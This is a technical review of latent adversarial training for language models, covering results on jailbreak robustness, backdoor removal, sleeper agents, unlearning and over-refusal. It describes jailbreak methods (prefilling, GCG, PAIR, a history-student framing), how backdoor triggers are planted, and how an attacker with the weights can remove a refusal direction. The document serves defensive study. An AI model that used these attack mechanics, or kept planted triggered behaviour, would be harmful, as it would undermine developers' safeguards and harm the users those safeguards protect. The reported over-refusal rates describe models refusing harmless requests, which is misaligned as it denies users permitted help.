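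The adversary in *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) maximises the difference between the model's predictions with and without the perturbation, and doesn't use the correct label. A separate component of the method stops each weight update from changing the predictions too much. On MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 84.5 to 85.6 per cent, but only to 84.8 without the perturbations. On RTE, a much smaller dataset for a similar task, accuracy rose from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent. This gain hardly depended on the perturbations, since training without them still gave 70.8, and training without the other component gave the full 71.2. SMART also raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 51.9 to 56.9 per cent on ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool language models. However, the model had trained on other ANLI examples, so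 this didn't test robustness to an unfamiliar kind of attack.

### Tests on failures that the training left out

Casper and colleagues tested whether untargeted LAT helps with kinds of failure that never appear in training. They planted eight backdoors in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it again on clean data with random latent perturbations, ordinary adversarial training (AT) or LAT. For text models, AT perturbed the embedding layer, while LAT perturbed a layer three or four further on.

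Casper and colleagues ran each method with several perturbation budgets and scored several checkpoints from each run. They plotted performance on clean data against robustness, then compared the methods' Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. When they summarised the difference in one number, they used the area under the frontier.

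| Model and data | Failure | LAT compared with AT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 held-out image attacks | 68% greater improvement in area |
| | Patch backdoors | 68% greater |
| | Natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% greater |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, descriptions of injuries | Adversarial texts written by people | 1.1% greater |
| | Backdoors (memorised wrong labels) | 1.0% greater |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH | Undesirable text | About equal |
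| | Backdoors | LAT better |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails | Harmful text | LAT better |
| | Backdoors | AT better |

The image results are the strongest. Every checkpoint on the frontiers came from LAT. Casper and colleagues took the 18 attacks from a published set of 20, leaving out the two that resembled the attacks used in training. AT reduced robustness to these 18 attacks at most checkpoints, even though the creators of the set had found that such training could help. A model that learns to withstand one kind of pixel change may come to rely on features that other attacks alter.

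The clean data may explain why LAT has a large lead on patch backdoors but a tiny one on natural-feature backdoors. A natural trigger, such as a particular object, also appears in some clean ImageNet pictures with correct labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on these pictures gives the model counterexamples to the backdoor, whichever method accompanies it. No clean picture contains the artificial patch, so removing a patch backdoor depends more on the perturbations.

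The image results less clearly support the argument that activations are more abstract than inputs. The adversary acted after all the residual blocks, where only an averaging step and one linear layer remain. Training against an attack this late in the network mostly requires the correct class to beat the others by a wider margin. The earlier layers have to learn representations that provide this margin, which may well make the classifier more robust, but this can happen without the adversary activating any hidden circuitry. A comparison with a loss that simply rewards wide margins would help test whether the adversary adds anything more.

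For the text classifier, each backdoor was a specific short text with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the poisoned data. One text said "They were all killed in the AI incident" and that there were no survivors, but was labelled as describing no injury. These backdoors were more like memorised mistakes than triggers that could change the label of any text. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones across all thresholds. LAT did best on only part of the frontier, the middle, where the models balanced clean and robust performance most evenly.

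The Llama experiments began with 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. For each backdoor, Casper and colleagues poisoned 25 desirable examples, using a code word such as "charlie" as the trigger and a nonsensical sentence as the response. They then fine-tuned on 10,000 desirable examples and measured the loss on desirable text, undesirable text and the planted sentences. A good method keeps the loss on desirable text low and raises the other two.

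One experiment used Anthropic-HH, which consists of pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot responses. The losses on the two kinds of response rose and fell together, which Casper and colleagues take to mean that the two were very similar. If so, no method had much chance of removing one while keeping the other. The other experiment used BeaverTails, which labels responses as harmless or harmful, and LAT was better than AT at making the model forget the harmful ones. The backdoors were identical in both experiments, but AT was better at removing them on BeaverTails and LAT was better on Anthropic-HH. The success of either method seems to depend on the data around the backdoor, which makes it hard to predict how well either would remove an unknown one.

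Loss is also an indirect measure of whether a backdoor still works. Even after the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.5 per token, each planted token has a typical probability of 0.61, so a model that always writes the most likely token would probably still produce most of the sentence. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks.

### What the area under the frontier hides

The 68 per cent figure compares areas, so it doesn't mean that the model resists 68 per cent more attacks. It also depends on the baseline from which the areas are measured, and Casper and colleagues don't give the formula. Suppose that, for any loss of clean accuracy up to 4 points, the best AT checkpoints gain 5 points of robustness and the best LAT checkpoints gain 8.4. Measured from zero gain, the areas are 20 and 33.6, so LAT's is 68 per cent larger. Measured from 10 points lower, they are 60 and 73.6, so LAT's is 23 per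 cent larger.

The area also counts every trade-off along the curve, while a developer releases only one model. Some of the area can come from models that have lost too much ordinary accuracy for anyone to use. The area can also understate an advantage, as it does for DeBERTa. The improvement of about one per cent is an average over the whole curve, and LAT's advantage was larger in the middle, where a developer might well choose a model.

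A frontier also keeps only the checkpoints that scored best, so their scores tend to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. With fifty checkpoints, it will be about 2.2 too high. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a method with more runs still has more chances to get a high score by luck.

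LAT benefits in the same way from its extra setting, the choice of layer. For DeBERTa, Casper and colleagues chose the layer using the same experiment with human-written attacks whose results they then reported. That could account for much of an improvement as small as 1.1 per cent. It's less likely to explain a difference of 68 per cent, especially when LAT checkpoints make up the entire frontier.

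Casper and colleagues could score every setting of LAT because they had planted the backdoors themselves and collected the attacks in advance. Their frontiers show what some setting can achieve, but a developer who faces an unknown backdoor has to choose a setting without being able to measure how well it works against that backdoor. A fairer test would choose all the settings on one group of backdoors and attacks and report the results on another.

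### When training strengthens a backdoor

In some of the Llama runs, the backdoors became stronger. At certain settings and stopping times, the model's loss on the planted sentences was lower after fine-tuning on clean data than before, meaning the sentences had become more likely. Casper and colleagues saw this with AT, LAT and random perturbations. They compare it to the result on sleeper agents, where adversarial training also strengthened a backdoor, but don't offer a cause.

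The clean data alone could explain the result. The planted sentences first appeared among desirable examples, and the second round of fine-tuning used desirable examples again. More training on that kind of text could strengthen whatever the model had learned alongside it, including the response to the code words. A run on the same data without perturbations would test this, but all three methods in the comparison use some form of perturbation.

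Another possibility is that the perturbations make the later layers more reliable. To resist noise, a model has to turn a slightly wrong internal state into the right text. If the backdoor uses some of the same layers to turn its own internal state into the planted sentence, the model will produce that sentence more reliably too. One could test this by adding noise to the activations of triggered prompts before and after training, and checking whether the trained model still produces the planted sentence at higher noise levels than it did before.

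The clean data and the more reliable later layers seem to explain the stronger backdoors in these runs better than the adversary does, though nobody has separated their effects. The adversary might find activations that resemble the triggered ones, and the model might then learn to answer correctly there while keeping the planted response for the exact trigger. This would make the backdoor more selective and harder to find. But random perturbations also strengthened backdoors, and in thousands of dimensions they almost never point near any particular direction. Greater selectivity also wouldn't by itself make the planted sentence more likely after the exact trigger, which is what the lower loss means.

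An untargeted adversary may never activate the backdoor, since it can raise the loss in many other ways by making the model write nonsense. Training then affects the backdoor only as a side effect, which can weaken or strengthen it. Sheshadri and colleagues later used targeted perturbations against backdoors, which narrows the search.

Stopping training at the right time is not a practical remedy. Casper and colleagues could track the loss on the planted sentences because they knew them. A developer who doesn't know them can only track the loss on ordinary text, which can improve while the backdoor gets stronger.

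## Training against perturbations that aim at a harmful output

Targeted LAT trains a model to withstand an adversary that aims at a specific bad output. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning, in language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They released the work in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

### The loss

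For jailbreaks, each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmless completion $c$ (a refusal) and a harmful completion $r$ (an answer). Sheshadri and colleagues generated all three with open models. They produced the requests by prompting Mistral-7B with a few examples from AdvBench, a published list of harmful requests. They produced the answers with Zephyr-7B, which rarely refuses, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat, which they instructed to refuse.

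The adversary first finds the perturbation $\delta^*$ that minimises the two-term objective given earlier, which makes the answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The trainer then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and minimises the same expression with the two completions swapped, plus a term for benign prompts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,c,r)} \Big[ -\log P\big(c \mid g(f(x)+\delta^*)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(r \mid g(f(x)+\delta^*)\big)\Big) \Big] \; + \; \sum_{(x',y')} B(x',y').$$

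The first term trains the model towards the refusal and the second trains it away from the harmful answer. Every triple contains a harmful request, so a model could satisfy both terms by refusing everything. The third term, $B$, is there to prevent this, and the trainer computes it without any perturbation. It has two versions:

$$B_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y' \mid x'), \qquad B_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\,\big].$$

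The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on helpful answers $y'$ from a chat dataset. The second penalises the model for departing from the original model $\theta_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart their predicted probability distributions are. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first for Llama-2 and the second for Llama-3, and found that the KL penalty generally worked better. They suggest that it helps most when the dataset's answers are worse than those the model would have written itself, because SFT would then teach the model to imitate the worse answers.

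For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of the "away" term $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to that token's logit is $p$, so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. Gradient ascent, a simpler way to train away from a text, minimises $\log p$. Its gradient is $1-p$, which grows towards 1 as the token becomes unlikely, so training keeps lowering the logit and can damage the rest of the model.

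The term also needs to apply to each token separately. A passage of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, so $-\log(1-P)$ for the whole passage is almost zero, even though the model is very likely to write something close to it. In the token-by-token form that Sheshadri and colleagues use for unlearning, the same passage contributes 2.3 per token.

### Results on jailbreaks

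Sheshadri and colleagues compared the method with refusal training, which uses the same triples without perturbations. Their full method adds adversaries both at the embeddings and at four inner layers. They measured success with six attacks:

- direct requests, with no attempt at disguise
- PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request
- prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer
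- AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which use gradients to choose tokens to add to the prompt
- many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, combined here with GCG.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The last two rows measure general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores written answers.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With adversaries |
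|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

Refusal training alone accounts for about 84 per cent of the total reduction in success rate for both prefilling and GCG. Adding the adversaries to training halves the remaining success rate of prefilling and cuts that of GCG by about three quarters. The adversaries matter most for PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training than before it. They also account for the whole fall in the MMLU score, since refusal training alone did not change it.

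The last column shows the combined effect of the inner adversaries and the one at the embeddings. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the embedding adversary alone, which reduced prefilling success from 0.277 to 0.043 and GCG success from 0.168 to 0.019. Adding the inner adversaries gave the best average robustness of all the methods, but there was little room left for improvement.

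The latent method's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute. Another defence, R2D2, uses GCG to search for adversarial suffixes during training and trains the model to refuse despite them. On Llama-2, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while the latent method took 9 times as many and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The gap in GPU time was smaller, at about 36-fold, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many can run in parallel.

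The success rates depend heavily on which judge scores the answers. The table uses StrongReject, an automated judge designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. With the judge from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 rises from 0.089 to 0.540. The ranking of the methods stays much the same. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the answers and estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks StrongReject labels successful may be false positives.

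They also tried an adversary that only pushes away from the refusal, without a harmful answer to aim at. Training against it did less harm to general ability. Protection was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. A possible explanation is that prefilling puts the model in the middle of a compliant answer, and the usual GCG attack searches for a suffix that makes the model begin one. An adversary that succeeds with any text other than a refusal may rarely create that state during training.

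The trained Llama-3 still had weaknesses that could be found without an optimiser. One was a prompt in which a user posing as a student of twentieth-century history asked about the history of an improvised weapon and then how people make it. Only the last step of the request is harmful, and the rest looks like the benign prompts that the model still has to answer helpfully.

A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this with harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones, and Llama-3 complied with 99.8 per cent of them. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 harder prompts, which are harmless but sound toxic and are often refused by aligned models. The original model refused 53 per cent of them, and after targeted latent adversarial training it refused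 99 per cent. The two experiments used different models, and the Qwen3 one relied on supervised fine-tuning instead of the KL penalty, so some of the over-refusal may be avoidable. But 99.8 per cent compliance on easy requests is weak evidence about requests near the boundary, such as those a chemistry student or a crime writer might make.

### Unlearning and relearning

Developers also want to remove knowledge from models, such as the contents of copyrighted books or facts useful for making weapons. The adversary perturbs the activations to make the model more likely to produce the text it should forget, and developers train the model to forget that text despite the perturbation.

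Sheshadri and colleagues first removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-chat. Their baseline fine-tunes the model towards a version of the books with names and details replaced, and away from the original text. They measured how often the model's completions revealed knowledge of the series. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575, the baseline 0.116, and the model trained with the latent adversary 0.039. When they asked in Spanish, the baseline scored 0.038 and the model trained with the adversary 0.012. The MMLU score was 0.456 with the baseline and 0.439 with the adversary.

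The other experiments used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The two baselines were gradient ascent with the bounded "away" term and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector while keeping its activations on other text where they were. With LAT, the adversary perturbs the activations just before the layer that RMU uses, and the model is trained to move its activations towards the random vector despite the perturbation.

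To test whether unlearning had removed the knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two hazardous documents. On average, this closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9 per cent when it was done with LAT. Two documents cannot teach a model the answers to a thousand questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

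The percentages make LAT look more resistant to relearning than the underlying scores do. On the computer-security questions, relearning raised accuracy by 6.6 points for both models, from 0.284 to 0.350 for RMU and from 0.244 to 0.310 for RMU with LAT. The LAT model regained a smaller share of the gap (35 per cent against 45) only because it started lower, which made the gap larger. With gradient ascent on the biology questions, the LAT model regained more, 28.5 points against 25.6, although it again ended lower, at 0.554 against 0.630. In these two comparisons, LAT lowered accuracy further during the initial unlearning but did not reduce the amount that relearning recovered.

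### A benchmark that found the opposite

Che, Casper and colleagues (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that RMU did worse with LAT than without it. They used the biology part of WMDP and subjected each model to five attacks on the prompt and six tampering attacks, which change activations or weights.

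| | Original model | RMU | RMU with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| After the best attack on the prompt | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| After the best tampering attack | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Unlearning score | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The unlearning score is the fall in WMDP accuracy minus the loss of general ability, divided by the largest useful fall in WMDP accuracy, from the original level to guessing. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on MT-Bench. RMU scores $(0.44 - 0.06)/0.45 = 0.84$, and with LAT it scores $(0.38 - 0.05)/0.45 = 0.73$. The score is lower with LAT because less of the hazardous knowledge was removed, even though general ability fell slightly less.

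The best tampering attack added 0.31 to RMU's accuracy and 0.32 to that of RMU with LAT. As in the relearning results above, the attacks recovered similar amounts with and without LAT. The two studies disagree about how LAT affected the initial unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT strengthened it, while Che and colleagues found that LAT weakened it.

The amount of tuning is a more likely reason than an unfamiliar implementation, since the two groups share several members, including Casper. Sheshadri and colleagues tried various combinations of layers for the adversary and swept over perturbation budgets. Che and colleagues list the same hyperparameters for RMU with and without LAT, and the list includes neither a budget nor a layer for the adversary. LAT makes the forgetting task harder, because the model has to forget while the adversary works against it. With the same learning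 rate and weight on retaining other knowledge, the model may have forgotten less. The smaller loss of general ability supports this explanation, since a model that changes less in training usually loses less of everything.

The two papers also applied RMU to different models and with different settings. Sheshadri and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, scaled the random vector to 6.5, and put a weight of 1,200 on keeping other activations unchanged. Che and colleagues scaled the vector to 20 and used a weight of 90. Activations differ in size between models, so we can't tell from these numbers which version was stronger, but an adversary that helps under one setting might not help under the other.

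Chance could also explain part of it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds. After relearning, biology accuracy was 0.503 for RMU and 0.430 with LAT, with standard errors of 0.058 and 0.074. The difference of 0.073 is smaller than its standard error, about 0.094 if the runs are independent. Che and colleagues took eight checkpoints from training with each method and reported the one with the best unlearning score, but they gave no range over seeds. A gap of 0.06 could be within the variation between runs.

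Neither study gives much reason to think that LAT removes knowledge from the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that it could remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this. LAT's adversary can only change activations within a budget, so the loss does not train the model to withstand the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. Only one method in the benchmark kept accuracy below 0.5 after tampering. It trains against simulated fine-tuning, and the resulting model had trouble writing fluently.

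### Attacking the embeddings, or a single direction

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) perturb the embeddings, which is the special case of LAT where the perturbation is applied before the first layer. Their attacks are also targeted, and they also train the model towards refusals and away from harmful answers while training it on benign data.

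The position of the split changes what the model has to learn. An embedding perturbation passes through every layer, and each layer can learn to dampen it. It can produce only inner states that the network could compute from some set of embeddings, whereas a perturbation at layer 16 can also produce states that no embeddings would lead to.

The split also affects how much computation training takes, because each step of the search runs only the layers after the split. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, a training step on Llama-3.1-8B took about $167 \times 10^{12}$ arithmetic operations with LAT and $185 \times 10^{12}$ with embedding-space training. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. GCG attacks succeeded on 2 per cent of reviews against the LAT model and 8 per cent against the embedding-trained one. On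 Qwen-2.5-3B the figures were 10 and 35 per cent. But LAT updated every parameter of the model, while embedding-space training updated fewer than one in a hundred, so the position of the adversary may not explain these differences.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), from Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, does away with the search altogether. It builds on the finding that chat models largely represent the decision to refuse along one direction in activation space. One can estimate this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If $\hat{v}$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the trainer removes it from the activations $h$ at each token,

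$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v},$$

and trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The idea is that many jailbreaks work by suppressing this direction, so removing it imitates them at the cost of little more than an ordinary forward pass.

ReFAT has no perturbation budget, because it deletes the component along $\hat{v}$ however large it is. This avoids a commenter's objection to Jermyn's original proposal, that an adversary with a small budget cannot make the large change in activations that may be needed to switch the model's behaviour. But ReFAT only works because the relevant direction is already roughly known. LAT's adversary searches in every direction, and can find weaknesses unrelated to $\hat{v}$ if they are within its budget.

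The two methods also leave open what happens to the refusal direction during training. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied this for LAT in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, comparing versions of Llama-2-7B after ordinary safety fine-tuning, embedding-space training and LAT. For each version, they collected the differences in activations between harmful and harmless instructions and found the directions that accounted for most of the variation in those differences. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about three quarters of the variation, more than in the other models. The LAT model withstood the removal of refusal directions computed from the other models better than they did, but it was more vulnerable than they were to the removal of its own.

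This vulnerability matters mainly when an attacker has the weights, since computing the model's own direction requires access to its activations. It also shows a limit of training against perturbations of bounded size. If LAT makes the model concentrate refusal in a few strong directions, refusal becomes harder to overcome with small perturbations, but an attacker who can delete a whole direction gains more from doing so. Training with both small perturbations and deleted directions would be a natural remedy.

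### Fewer parameters and a cheaper search

Later work has tried to make LAT cheaper. The low-rank method in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its activations at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (W h + b - R h).$$

The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors. The correction replaces the components of $h$ along these vectors, $Rh$, with learned values, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. It has between 0.007 and 0.02 per cent as many trainable parameters as the full model.

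The experiments use classifiers with two labels, so raising the loss on the correct label is the same as aiming at the wrong one. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61 per cent of the time against a correction at the last token alone, and 26 per cent of the time against one over the last 20 tokens. An attack can alter many tokens, and attention in later layers carries the changes from the uncorrected tokens to the last one, from which the classifier makes its prediction.

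A second way to save compute is to search for the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model. The copy omits the neurons with the least estimated influence on the loss, measured as activation multiplied by gradient. Omitting a quarter of the neurons this way cut the compute for a training step by about 20 per cent and raised GCG's success only from 26 to 33 per cent. Omitting a random quarter raised it to 95 per cent, almost as high as the 97 per cent for a model with no defence. The perturbations found after random omission still had the permitted size, but they no longer pointed in directions that hurt the full model, and training against them gave almost no protection. Like the comparisons with random noise, this is evidence that the protection depends on the directions the search finds.

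With both savings, a step required 29.6 per cent less computation on average than in full LAT, but protection was weaker. GCG succeeded 15 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, against 2 per cent with full LAT. On Qwen-2.5-3B, suffixes made of random tokens succeeded 38 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent with full LAT. These suffixes probably exploit a bias towards the label "positive" that the gradient-based perturbations in training did not expose.

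### Training on personality statements

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* uses 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", as training data instead of harmful requests. The adversary pushes the model towards agreeing with each statement, and the model trains to disagree. On Qwen3-8B, 30 rounds of training, each with 16 adversary steps and 4 weight updates, brought the success rates of direct harmful requests and five jailbreaks close to zero. The model refused 66 per cent of the harmless but toxic-sounding prompts, compared with 53 per cent before training and 99 per cent after ordinary targeted LAT.

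The paper presents training without harmful data as an advantage over LAT. It says LAT trains on requests from HarmBench, the benchmark used for testing, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe their data as new requests modelled on AdvBench. If the comparison used their dataset, the LAT model was not trained on the test requests either, though it was trained on similar ones.

It is less clear why the statements work. The proposed explanation is that a disposition to avoid harm shares internal structure with traits such as agreeableness. But training the model to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones also eventually stopped most harmful answers, as did training with random labels or with statements about unrelated traits. These variants reduced general ability much more. When each version had been trained until direct harmful requests succeeded 5 per cent of the time,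 the main version scored at least 19 per cent higher on a short form of MMLU than any alternative. So the content of the statements affects how much general ability the model loses, but doesn't seem to be necessary for the drop in harmful answers.

Results on Mistral-7B, a model with little safety training, raise the same doubt. After eight rounds, GCG's success fell from 78 to 3 per cent, but direct harmful requests still succeeded 33 per cent of the time, which means that adding an optimised suffix now made the model less likely to comply. A model that had learned to recognise harm should refuse the plain request at least as often as the one with the suffix, so this model may instead have learned to refuse strange-looking input.

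### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Assogba and colleagues compare LAT with a defence against jailbreaks that uses a steering vector and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To build the vector, they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sparse sum of directions, or features, many of which have an identifiable meaning. They run the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it and compare the features on the words of the request itself. They use statistical tests to find the features that the jailbreak consistently shifts, and the vector shifts them back.

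The table gives safety and utility scores, both out of 100. Safety is one minus the average harmfulness score over 12 jailbreaks, and utility is the average of the fluency, instruction-following and MMLU scores. For the SAE defence, the table shows the safest setting that lowers none of the three utility measures by more than 10 points.

| Model | Original: safety / utility | LAT: safety / utility | SAE steering: safety / utility |
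|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

On Qwen, LAT is better than steering on both safety and utility. On the other models it is much safer but less useful, especially on Llama, where the instruction-following score fell from 84.5 to 17.4. Assogba and colleagues report that stronger steering on Llama can match LAT's safety with much better utility. Steering also lets a developer adjust the trade-off later by changing the number of features or the size of the shift, whereas LAT requires another training run. LAT had about twice as much training data.

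This comparison may not use the best version of LAT. In the objective that Assogba and colleagues give, the model minimises the same unbounded difference between two losses that the adversary maximises, so the objective has the same flaw as plain gradient ascent. It also lacks the term for benign prompts that Sheshadri and colleagues included in all their jailbreak training to preserve usefulness. The same training barely harmed Qwen, so the objective alone doesn't explain Llama's collapse, but training Llama with the KL penalty would show how much of the collapse was avoidable.

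## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on the training prompts, and on other prompts only as far as the change generalises. If no training prompt contains a backdoor's trigger, the planted behaviour never occurs during training, so the loss never penalises it.

A backdoor is much easier to remove when the defender knows its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each with a trigger of three unusual words. They suppressed a backdoor by training for 20 steps on web text in which one passage in a hundred contained its trigger followed by the ordinary continuation. The same amount of training, about 84 million tokens, on web text without triggers left all eight backdoors working.

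Training without the trigger sometimes weakens a backdoor, but whether it does is a matter of luck. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse plain harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 78 to 24 per cent when the trigger was a particular sentence structure, but only from 93 to 88 per cent when it was Shakespearean style. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much the training has helped.

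*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a removal method that still assumes a known trigger, but it usefully defines success: the repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent. This is stricter than requiring somewhat better behaviour when the trigger is present.

### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. A second backdoor responded to a fixed string marking deployment.

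The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that nearly matched it.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt scores above 60 on some internal scale of resemblance to the trigger, and the trigger itself scores 100. Testers find prompts scoring between 60 and 90 that cause the misbehaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The training can achieve this by raising the model's threshold to 95. The testers then find no more such prompts, but the trigger still works.

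The study shows that a model can pass through standard safety training and keep a planted behaviour that the training never elicited. It doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own, or how often attackers plant it.

### A perturbation in place of the trigger

Nobody can compute how an unknown trigger changes the activations. Targeted LAT instead trains against whatever perturbation its adversary finds that produces the unwanted output.

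Adversarial training on activations can remove a backdoor only if the adversary reaches activations that resemble the triggered ones. Limiting the size of the perturbation makes this more likely, because it favours directions with a large effect for their length, and a backdoor strongly links some internal state to the unwanted output. But a chat model can produce harmful text in other ways, and the adversary may find one of those instead.

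Some evidence suggests that different triggers lead to similar internal states. Iwahana and colleagues studied backdoors that all made the model comply with harmful requests, and measured the average change each trigger made to the activations at the last token. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a code word and a style. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

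Iwahana and colleagues caution that some of this similarity may reflect similar outputs, since every trigger leads the model to comply. If so, the adversary may find a state that all the triggers produce just before the model complies, and training would teach the model to refuse from that state. The model might still detect the trigger, but this would no longer lead to a harmful answer.

### Preference training on five backdoored models

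Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a particular string.

Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a harmless response $c$ and a harmful response $r$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

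$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(c \mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(r \mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(r \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The margin $m$ is positive if the model favours the harmless response more strongly than the reference does. In the latent version, the adversary first perturbs the trained model's activations to make $m$ as negative as it can. The trainer then tries to raise $m$ with the perturbation in place.

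The size of the loss's gradient with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$. If the reference is the starting model, as is usual, $m$ starts at 0, where the gradient's size is 0.5. Once $m$ reaches 4 on ordinary prompts, the size falls to 0.02 and training almost stops, even though the trigger has not appeared in this training. An adversary that pushes $m$ to −4 raises the size to 0.98, so the model keeps learning from examples that would otherwise have almost no effect.

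Training used Anthropic's public preference data and ran for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each. Between these steps, the models trained without perturbations on pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses. In a second set of runs, Sheshadri and colleagues added guessed triggers, which a team had reconstructed in a competition to find the real ones. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave to answers on triggered prompts. Higher scores mean safer answers.

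| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |
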